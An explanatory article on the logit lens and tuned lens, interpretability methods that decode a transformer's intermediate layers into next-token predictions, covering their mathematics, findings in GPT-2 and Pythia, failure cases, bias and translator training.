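# The Logit Lens and the Tuned Lens: What Intermediate Layers of a Transformer Reveal About Its Predictions

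## How a transformer arrives at its next-token prediction

The logit lens and the tuned lens are two methods for studying how a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, forms its predictions. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts what comes next only after the last one. Both methods turn the state of an earlier layer into a prediction of the same form, so an observer can follow the prediction from layer to layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

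The two lenses belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's output by how its internal parts work. Suppose a lens already ranks "Paris" first at layer 20 of a 48-layer model. How far this supports the conclusion that the model has arrived at "Paris" by that layer depends on what the remaining layers do to the state and on how a state becomes a prediction.

### Tokens and vectors

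A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, before the transformer processes it. Each model family splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for teaching interpretability. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can take as input or produce. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

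A transformer converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in a learned table called the embedding matrix. The vector has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. To represent the token's position in the text, GPT-2 adds a second vector to the first, while many later models incorporate position through the attention mechanism described below.

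Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". A decoder-only transformer, the kind used for text generation, computes a prediction at every position in the prompt, but only the prediction at the last token, "of", determines the next word. The vector at that position starts as the embedding of "of", which contains no information about Italy or amphitheatres. After the last layer, the vector must produce a high score for "Rome" if the model is to predict it.

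### What each layer adds

The vector at a token position goes by the name of residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is a hidden state, here written $h_l$ for layer $l$. In the notation of Belrose and colleagues, a layer performs the update

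$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ stands for everything the layer computes. For a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

The final hidden state is therefore any earlier hidden state plus all the updates that come after it. Because each update is added, information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read, which frees up room.

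The update $F_l$ has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The attention output is added to the old hidden state, and then the feed-forward output is added to that sum (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In current models, each part works on a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself is not normalised until the very end. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

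The feed-forward network consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them, and it processes each position separately. If transformers had nothing else, the prediction after "of" would be the same in every sentence that contains "of", apart from any effect of its position. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point with a "zero-layer" transformer, which only embeds a token and converts the embedding directly into scores for the next token. At best, such a model reproduces the statistics of adjacent pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

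Attention brings in information from other positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes, for the current position, a weight for every position up to and including that one. To get the weights, the head derives a "query" vector from the current hidden state and a "key" vector from the hidden state at each of those positions, takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. It then computes a weighted sum of "value" vectors, which it also derives from those hidden states, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the current position's stream. A mask gives later positions a weight of zero, because otherwise the model would have access to the token it has to predict. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through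 Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the full input.

Attention is the only component that carries information between positions, as Jurafsky and Martin stress. The formula $F_l(h_l)$ is shorthand, since the update at one position also depends on the hidden states at all earlier positions. This affects what a lens can show, because a later layer can bring in information that the current hidden state does not yet contain.

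Induction heads, a well-studied case, are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again, the head attends to the token after the first "vintage" and raises the score of "cars". Before the layer where this happens, the hidden state at the second "vintage" may contain no information about "cars", even though that information exists at another position in the model. A method that reads only this hidden state can then at best produce a reasonable guess, however much the method is improved.

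### From the final hidden state to probabilities

After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one column per vocabulary token, and the product is one score, or logit, per token:

$$u = \text{Norm}(h_L)\, W_U$$

A token's logit is high when the normalised state points in the direction of that token's column of $W_U$ and low when it points away. Many models reuse the transpose of the embedding matrix for this step instead of learning a separate matrix. Every hidden state in the model has the right length to be multiplied by $W_U$, so we can also apply $W_U$ to the state after layer 12, which is the idea behind the logit lens.

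The final hidden state is a sum, so the logits are nearly a sum as well. Ferrando and colleagues split a token's logit into contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward network. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the entire sum, so the split is exact only if one holds that number fixed.

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

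$$p_v = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft chapter of the textbook, give an example with a vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

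The software running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A long answer therefore takes many passes through the layers, so "early" can mean either an early layer within one pass or an early token in the answer.

### Measuring predictions

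The simplest measure for comparing predictions from different layers is rank, a token's place in the list ordered by probability. In the example, "the" has rank 2. Rank is useful when an intermediate layer does not yet put the final answer first. As nostalgebraist points out, having the answer in the top ten is already much better than having it somewhere among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

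Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of $-\log p_v$ over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The four-word distribution above has an entropy of about 1.75 bits, a little below the 2 bits of four equally likely words. A distribution that puts all its probability on one word has an entropy of zero, whether or not that word is correct.

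Perplexity, by contrast, depends on whether the model's predictions are right, because it compares them with the tokens that actually occur in a text. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is calculated by multiplying together the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token, inverting the product, and taking the $n$-th root. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. A lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because the value depends on how many tokens the text contains.

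The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions with each other. For a reference distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the final layer's distribution $P$ gives "Rome" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, while an intermediate layer's readout $Q$ gives each 0.5. The "Rome" term of the KL divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.76, and the "Paris" term is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), about −0.23, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical, and it grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero on a token to which $P$ gives nonzero probability.

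KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the intermediate distribution as the reference, the same example gives 0.74 bits. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and its values in a plot by layer do not measure lengths along a path towards the output, though such a plot can suggest that they do. After a commenter raised this issue, nostalgebraist added a correction to the original post.

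A readout can also have a low KL divergence from the model's output but a high perplexity. This happens when it closely matches a final-layer prediction that is wrong about the text. KL divergence is the better test of whether a readout is faithful to the model, and perplexity is the better test of how well it predicts text.

### Probes, ablations and patches

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into observational ones, which read a model's internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change the state and measure the effect on the output.

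A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from a transformer's hidden states. High accuracy on new examples shows that the probe can extract information about the property from the hidden states, but not that the transformer uses that information. Belrose and colleagues note that probes can rely on features unrelated to the transformer's own performance.

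An ablation removes part of the model's computation, such as the output of one attention head or one direction in a hidden state, to measure how the model's output changes. The crudest method overwrites the values with zeros. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider replacing the values with their average over a dataset slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

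Activation patching replaces a hidden state, or a component's output, with the one the model computed for a different prompt. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the internal values, and inserts some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the inserted values were enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. The method tests only what differs between the prompts, so it would not reveal a part of the model that treats all landmarks alike.

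Researchers can use these tools to test three easily confused claims about a hidden state. An answer is recoverable from the state if a decoder of some stated class, such as a linear probe, can extract it. The model uses the information if changing it in the state changes the model's output. The model has committed to the answer if its preference for that answer remains stable through the rest of its computation. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a model as committed once the eventual answer leads by a set margin, provided it then stays ahead until it appears in the text.

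## The logit lens: decoding intermediate layers with the model's own output matrix

### Setting the remaining updates to zero

Since the residual stream is a running sum, we can write the model's logits in terms of the hidden state $h_l$ at any layer $l$ and the updates that follow it:

$$u = \text{Norm}\big(h_l + F_l(h_l) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})\big)\, W_U$$

The logit lens sets every update in this sum to zero and leaves the rest of the formula alone:

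$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The method needs no training, because the normalisation and $W_U$ come with the model. One pass through the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, gives 48 distributions over the vocabulary at each token position. Belrose and colleagues call such a sequence a prediction trajectory. After the last layer there are no updates left to drop, so the last distribution is always the model's actual output, and only the earlier ones are informative.

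Researchers apply the normalisation differently. In the original post, nostalgebraist normalised the hidden state but left out the learned scale and offset, while Belrose and colleagues apply the whole final LayerNorm. The formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, has no normalisation. The scale and offset can change how the tokens rank, so two implementations may produce different top tokens for the same state.

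The review describes the readout as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. More exactly, it is the result of skipping the remaining layers and applying the output matrix, and the model was never trained to predict this way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, gives this as the reason the readout's probabilities can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers.

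The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they add nothing, which is a crude estimate, but some researchers do not want an estimate of what those layers add. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the lens to measure how close each state is to one that yields the answer directly, whatever later layers may do to it. *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising the flow of information in transformers, keeps the plain lens because its aim was to explore the model's interim hypotheses rather than to match its final output more closely. Researchers who want a better approximation can add correction terms. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) treats the logit lens as the simplest case of a scheme that resembles a Taylor series, in which higher-order terms extend the basic readout.

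The formula also works on any vector of the right length. In 2022 Geva and colleagues applied it to the vectors that feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, and Dar and colleagues applied it to whole parameter matrices, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) recounts. The top tokens for such a vector sometimes form a recognisable group, such as prepositions or countries. Belrose and colleagues checked this against randomly shuffled matrices in a small model from EleutherAI's open Pythia family. Most of the attention directions they examined were no more interpretable than the random ones, but a minority clearly were.

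### What the lens showed in GPT-2

For the main example in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The top tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, although not every position went through all these phases. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After the fragment "aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then settled on a comma, where the abstract has "billion". The readouts therefore converged on the model's output even where that output was wrong.

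The model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers, though not always ranked first. According to nostalgebraist, the later layers mostly seemed to refine a fairly good guess.

GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix for unembedding, so applying the lens to a token's embedding before any layer has run puts nearly all the probability on the input token. After a single layer, the readout was already closer, in KL divergence, to the final output 47 layers later than to the input. This was surprising because one might expect the readout to change gradually from input to output across the layers. The post concluded that GPT-2 discards its inputs almost at once and "thinks in predictive space".

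An addendum to the post weakens that conclusion. When nostalgebraist used the input instead of the output as the reference distribution, the jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for such a large vocabulary. Its rank also depended on context, since three commas in the same passage had very different trajectories across the layers. The lens therefore showed that the input token quickly stops being the top candidate, but not that the model discards it.

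In another test, the text says that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts a second "plasma", but the word ranks poorly in the readouts until the very last layers. This puzzled nostalgebraist, because the repetition is obvious and the model must have kept the word somewhere in order to copy it. An induction head in one of the last layers may copy "plasma" from its first occurrence only at that point. Alternatively, the information may arrive earlier, in a form that $W_U$ does not turn into a high score for "plasma". The logit lens cannot distinguish between these explanations.

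At the first occurrence of "plasma", the input token remained unusually prominent in later readouts. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But nostalgebraist also noted that, by that reasoning, the fragments "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract should have been equally worth preserving, and their ranks fell much further.

The post calls the method a lens because it is one way of extracting information from the hidden states. The hidden states may also contain information that token scores do not reveal, so the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". Lincroft and colleagues likewise say that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top token.

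### Why the readouts make sense at all

GPT-2's training did not require its intermediate states to be decodable with the output matrix, but many of them are, and nostalgebraist proposed two reasons why. One is the residual connection. A layer can leave the state unchanged by adding nothing, so a direction that represents "Rome" after one layer will tend to represent "Rome" after the next unless training favors changing it.

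The other reason is weight decay, a training penalty that grows with the square of the model's weights, so one large change is penalized more than many small ones. If a computation requires a total change of 1 and the penalty for each step is the square of its size, doing it in a single layer gives a penalty of 1, while spreading it over ten layers that each contribute 0.1 gives a total of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Training should therefore spread a computation over many layers, each of which moves the state a little further towards the output.

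Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such gradual change in Pythia 6.9B, a model with 32 layers. They removed one layer at a time by setting its update to zero. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. They also found that in every layer, at least 95% of the updates pointed slightly away from the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. These results are consistent with a prediction that improves in small steps. They do not by themselves justify the logit lens, because the lens removes all the remaining layers together, and individually negligible changes can add up to a large one.

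An earlier experiment suggests that residual connections alone do not explain why intermediate layers can be decoded this way. Some months before nostalgebraist's post, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied essentially the same technique to BERT, a model that learns to restore hidden words in a sentence. Kao and colleagues gave the model complete sentences and passed the states of every layer to its output layer. In most of the models they tried, the intermediate layers returned the correct input token more than 80% of the time. The exception was BERT-large, which was much less accurate than BERT-base, particularly in the early layers. Both models have residual connections and LayerNorm, so Kao and colleagues argued that these features alone cannot explain the effect.

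The BERT result also differs from the GPT-2 result in what counts as a prediction. BERT outputs the token at the current position, so a readout that matches the input may be either left over from the input or a finished prediction. GPT-2 outputs the next token, which makes it possible to distinguish the two.

The original post also described GPT-2's shared matrix as a dictionary for converting between tokens and internal vectors at any depth. Many newer models have no such shared dictionary. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models learn separate input and output matrices, while the smaller Qwen3 models share one. The paper compares the two matrices in a version of OLMo-1B that keeps them separate, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and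 0 for perpendicular ones. The input and output vectors of the same token had an average similarity of only 0.012. Even with the best linear map from one set to the other, the average was 0.574.

When a model has separate input and output matrices, we have no reason to expect the lens to return the input token at the lowest layer. The lens can still work at higher layers, because its formula contains only the output matrix. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held with philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the list "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Sharing one matrix doesn't guarantee that the lens works well either, since it works badly on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has a shared matrix.

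### A model the lens would misread

A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 does and still have intermediate layers that look like nonsense through the lens. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could begin by rotating the state it receives. A rotation loses no information, and later layers could account for it, but the states in between would no longer line up with the output matrix.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional states and only two tokens, "cat" with output vector (1, 0) and "dog" with output vector (0, 1). This example omits normalisation for simplicity. The state at a middle layer is (0, 2). A later layer swaps the two coordinates, so the final state is (2, 0).

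At the middle layer, the lens computes a logit of 0 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The softmax gives "dog" a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88. The final state's logits are reversed, so the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. The KL divergence from the model's output to the readout is about 2.2 bits.

The residual connection does not prevent this, because the later layer only has to add the update (2, −2) to turn (0, 2) into (2, 0).

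Two different models could produce these numbers. In the first, the later layer swaps the coordinates on every prompt. The state (0, 2) is then how this model represents "cat" at the middle layer, and a learned map that swaps the coordinates back would fully recover the answer. In the second, the middle state favours "dog", and the later layer adds (2, −2) only on this prompt, because attention has brought in new information from an earlier word. On a single prompt, the logit lens shows "dog" turning into "cat" in both cases. Telling the models apart would require comparing many prompts or changing the middle state and observing the output. This illustrates the complaint in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the logit lens is correlational and not causal.

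### Models on which the lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that extended the post to models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, and CTRL. The plain lens failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family. As a remedy, the notebook introduced a variant that keeps the last layer of the model and skips only the layers between it and $h_l$:

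$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_l) = \text{Norm}\big(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big)\, W_U$$

In the cat and dog example, keeping the last layer would repair the readout completely if that layer exchanged the coordinates, but would do nothing if an earlier layer did. In GPT-Neo the repair was only partial. Belrose and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with the last layer kept.

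They had similar trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these models, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible next one. A reader could easily mistake the input token for a prediction, particularly in text where words repeat. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist saw the input token lose its lead after one layer. The logit lens can thus extract different kinds of information from different models, and Belrose and colleagues found that the kind also varies between layers of one model. This makes it risky to compare models by the layer at which an answer first appears.

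The usual explanation for the logit lens's failures is that it assumes all layers use the same coordinate system. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a different lens, says that the logit lens makes this assumption and gives uninterpretable readouts in earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* calls the logit lens a standard readout with a well-documented failure at middle layers.

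Researchers deal with the problem in different ways. *The Latin Substrate* analyses only the last ten layers, where the readouts contain recognisable word fragments, and treats these readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) rejects the direct projection as unreliable and uses the tuned lens instead. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but an analysis restricted to late layers can't show whether the answer was absent earlier or present but unreadable.

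### Bias, and why a trajectory is not a chain of beliefs

A readout may look sensible and still favour some tokens systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the lens's distribution at a given layer over all positions in a large sample of text, and do the same for the model's final distribution. If the two averages, $\bar q_l$ and $\bar p$, assign the same probability to every token in the vocabulary, the lens is unbiased at that layer. Otherwise, the size of the bias is the KL divergence between them:

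$$\text{bias}_l = D_{KL}(\bar p \parallel \bar q_l)$$

The logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the average output of Pythia 160M differs from that of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token the model favours is typically too low by a factor of $2^4$, or 16. At 5 bits the factor is 32. The bias also sets a minimum for the average error of individual predictions, because the KL divergence between two averages cannot exceed the average of the individual divergences. In these layers, the readout must therefore differ from the model's output by at least 4 to 5 bits, averaged over positions.

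A lens can have low bias and still be inaccurate. Suppose the model in the earlier example outputs "cat" on half of all prompts and "dog" on the other half, always with the same confidence, and its later layer always swaps the coordinates. The lens then predicts the wrong animal every time, but its average distribution is 50–50, the same as the model's, so its bias is zero.

Belrose and colleagues use the bias to argue against reading a trajectory as a belief that changes in response to evidence. New evidence may raise or lower a rational agent's estimate, but the expected change has to be zero. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will on average raise your estimate of the chance of rain from 30% to 50%, your estimate should already be 50%.

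The logit lens violates this rule whenever its bias is known. Suppose that at layer 10 it gives "the" an average probability of 0.2%, while the final layer gives it 4%, which matches how often "the" actually comes next. A bookmaker who set prices by the layer-10 readout would charge an average of 0.2 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is "the". The ticket is worth 4 cents on average, so a buyer could take every such bet without looking at the text and earn about 3.8 cents per ticket, with no limit on the total.

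This means the readouts can't be interpreted as the beliefs of a rational agent that receives new evidence from each layer. They may still contain information, because a user can correct for a known, constant bias. The lens may be misreporting a well-behaved internal estimate, as it does in the cat and dog example, or the intermediate state may not contain anything that should be called an estimate of the next token. Training rewards only the model's final distribution, so it doesn't directly push the earlier layers to maintain consistent odds.

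## The tuned lens: a learned affine map for each layer

### A constant in place of the missing updates

The logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B shows that setting the later updates to zero is wrong even on average, because the later layers consistently raise the scores of some tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore start by replacing the sum of the missing updates with a constant vector $b_l$, which they learn once for each layer:

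$$\text{Norm}(h_l + b_l)\, W_U$$

Suppose the logit lens in the bookmaker example gives "the" a probability of 0.2% on every prompt, while the model gives it 4% on average. A constant that raises the logit of "the" by 3 and leaves the other logits unchanged would multiply the odds of "the" by $e^3$, or about 20, and bring the readout to about 4%.

Adding a constant is not enough when the later layers change different states in different ways. The cat and dog model that swaps its coordinates on every prompt adds (2, −2) to the state (0, 2) and (−2, 2) to the state (2, 0). If the two states are equally common, these updates average to zero, and by symmetry the best constant is also zero, so the lens would still rank the wrong animal first every time, with an error of 2.2 bits.

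### Drift between layers

Belrose and colleagues found signs of such changes of coordinates in real models. The covariance matrix of a layer's hidden states shows how much each dimension varies across a large sample of text and which dimensions vary together. Two layers that represent the same features in the same coordinates should have similar covariance matrices. In Pythia 12B, the similarity fell gradually as the distance between layers grew, a pattern they call representational drift.

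To see this gradual decline, they first had to remove two dimensions that appear at layer 4 and have such high variance that they dominate the comparison. Other researchers had already found a few such dimensions in many transformers. These dimensions can distort a logit lens readout through the normalisation alone. If a state has 1,600 entries, of which 1,599 have a size of about 1 and one has a size of 100, the root mean square, by which RMSNorm divides, is about 2.7. Without the large entry it would be about 1. The large entry therefore shrinks the contribution of all the others to the logits by a factor of about 2.7. If later layers change the size of that entry, the final state isn't shrunk by the same factor.

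The tuned lens deals with drift by multiplying the state by a learned matrix $A_l$ before adding the constant:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l A_l + b_l)\, W_U$$

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Belrose and colleagues call the matrix $A_l$ and the constant $b_l$ together the translator for layer $l$. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the software that the research organisations FAR and EleutherAI released with the method, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. An affine map can undo all three changes, but it applies the same rule to every prompt and can't read from other token positions.

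For the cat and dog model, the right translator has a constant of zero and the matrix

$$A_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the coordinates, so it turns (0, 2) into (2, 0). The readout now gives "cat" a probability of 0.88, exactly as the model does, and the KL divergence falls from 2.2 bits to zero.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) points out that the released code computes the translator as $h_l + h_l W_l + b_l$, which makes $A_l$ the identity matrix plus $W_l$. In the example, $h_l W_l$ is (2, −2), the same update that the later layer adds. So the learned part of a translator, $h_l W_l + b_l$, is an affine function of the current state that estimates everything the remaining layers will add to it.

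### Training a translator

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $P$ to the readout $Q_l$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P \parallel Q_l)\big]$$

The average runs over many token positions in ordinary text, and the language model's weights stay fixed. Each layer has its own translator, which starts as the identity map with a constant of zero, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues train for 250 steps with 262,144 tokens per step, about 65.5 million tokens in total. According to the software's guide *Training and evaluating lenses*, the lenses for the Pythia models are trained on the validation split of the Pile, the dataset on which those models were trained. The guide's example evaluation command uses 16.4 million tokens from the test split.

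Training translators for all layers takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and Belrose and colleagues released trained translators for commonly used models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows the same training recipe, including the number of steps and tokens. It also confirms that a translator with all its learned parameters set to zero reproduces the logit lens.

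The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the token that actually comes next in the text. A lens trained on the actual next tokens could pick up regularities in the hidden states that help predict the text but that the model doesn't use. Its readouts would then be worse evidence about the model, even though they predicted the text better.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) shows that hidden states can contain information that a model's final predictions don't reflect. The paper gives six open models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with a hidden state, so the true probabilities for the next symbol can be calculated exactly. It trains one set of lenses to match these probabilities. At most layers, the lenses came closer to the true probabilities than the models' own outputs did. The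 paper notes that a lens trained this way may reveal mechanisms that the model doesn't use.

Using the model's output as the target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The lens no longer gains anything from information irrelevant to the output, but it can still rely on a feature that correlates with the output even if the model doesn't use that feature to produce it. Belrose and colleagues test for this separately, with an ablation method called causal basis extraction.

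The translator is also deliberately kept small. A more flexible lens could learn a new output matrix for each layer. In the largest GPT-2, each matrix would have 1,600 × 50,257 parameters, or about 80 million. All 48 layers would need 3.9 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself has. A translator for the same model has only about 2.6 million parameters per layer. Because the lens keeps $W_U$, the translator has to produce a substitute for the final hidden state, and tokens with similar output vectors still get similar scores.

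Translators need many more parameters in total when researchers want to read more than the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) places lenses at about six points in every layer, including the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Full translators for all these points would have nearly half as many parameters as the model itself, so the paper uses low-rank maps, which are products of two much thinner matrices.

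### Accuracy and transfer

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, its readouts had lower perplexity than those of the logit lens throughout the intermediate layers, and they varied less between models. The tuned lens also removed most of the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and produced usable readouts from BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the families on which the logit lens had failed. In BLOOM-560M it had a clear advantage whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) extends the method to recurrent language models, which also build their predictions by adding updates to a residual stream.

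These results show that an affine map recovers much more of the final prediction from intermediate states. A trained lens can be expected to beat an untrained one on the quantity it was trained to match, but the improvement is not due to memorisation, because the evaluation used text that was not used to train the translators.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a translator works on layers for which it was not trained. They define the transfer penalty as the increase in prediction error when the translator for one layer is applied to the states of another. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was small for neighbouring layers. Across pairs of layers, it had a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of their covariance matrices. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the pairs from most to least similar also ranks them from smallest to largest penalty. Moving a translator from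 a layer with the high-variance dimensions to one without them also produced a larger penalty than the reverse.

This fits the explanation that representations drift gradually and translators correct for the drift. The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearby layers probably resemble each other in many ways, any of which could make a translator transfer well.

Translators also transfer between related models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on Vicuna and built another by combining LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's output matrix. On general text, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per token higher with LLaMA's translators than with the lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning therefore changed little about the relation between intermediate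 states and outputs that the lens relies on. However, both results are averages, and a change that affects the model only on rare prompts would barely affect an average.

### What the loss rewards

The documentation by FAR and EleutherAI says that the tuned lens shows "the best prediction that can be made" from an intermediate state. The training loss determines what "best" means here. Consider all the contexts in which the model has the same hidden state $h$ at layer $l$. The final distribution $P$ can differ between them, because later layers may bring in different information from earlier tokens. Let $\bar P_h$ be the average of these final distributions. A lens that sees only $h$ has to give the same readout $Q_l$ in all these contexts. Its expected loss, given $h$, is

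$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)\,\Big|\,h\Big] - \sum_v \bar P_h(v) \log Q_l(v)$$

The lens has no influence on the first term. The second term is smallest when $Q_l$ equals $\bar P_h$. The loss over all states then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P \parallel Q_l)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P \parallel \bar P_h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\bar P_h \parallel Q_l)\big]$$

The first part measures how much the final output varies between contexts with the same state, and the second measures how far the readout is from the best possible one. A better decoder can reduce the second part to zero, but no decoder that reads only this state can reduce the first.

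The best readout is thus a forecast of the model's output. In the second version of the cat and dog model, the middle state (0, 2) favours "dog", but a later layer sometimes adds (2, −2) because of an earlier word. Suppose this happens in 30% of the contexts that produce the state. The model then ends with a probability of 0.88 for "cat" in 30% of cases and 0.12 in the other 70%. The best forecast for "cat" is the average, 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.35. The translator learns this average from the training text. The model never outputs it, and no layer has to compute it. Even the best translator therefore has an average error of about 0.4 bits.

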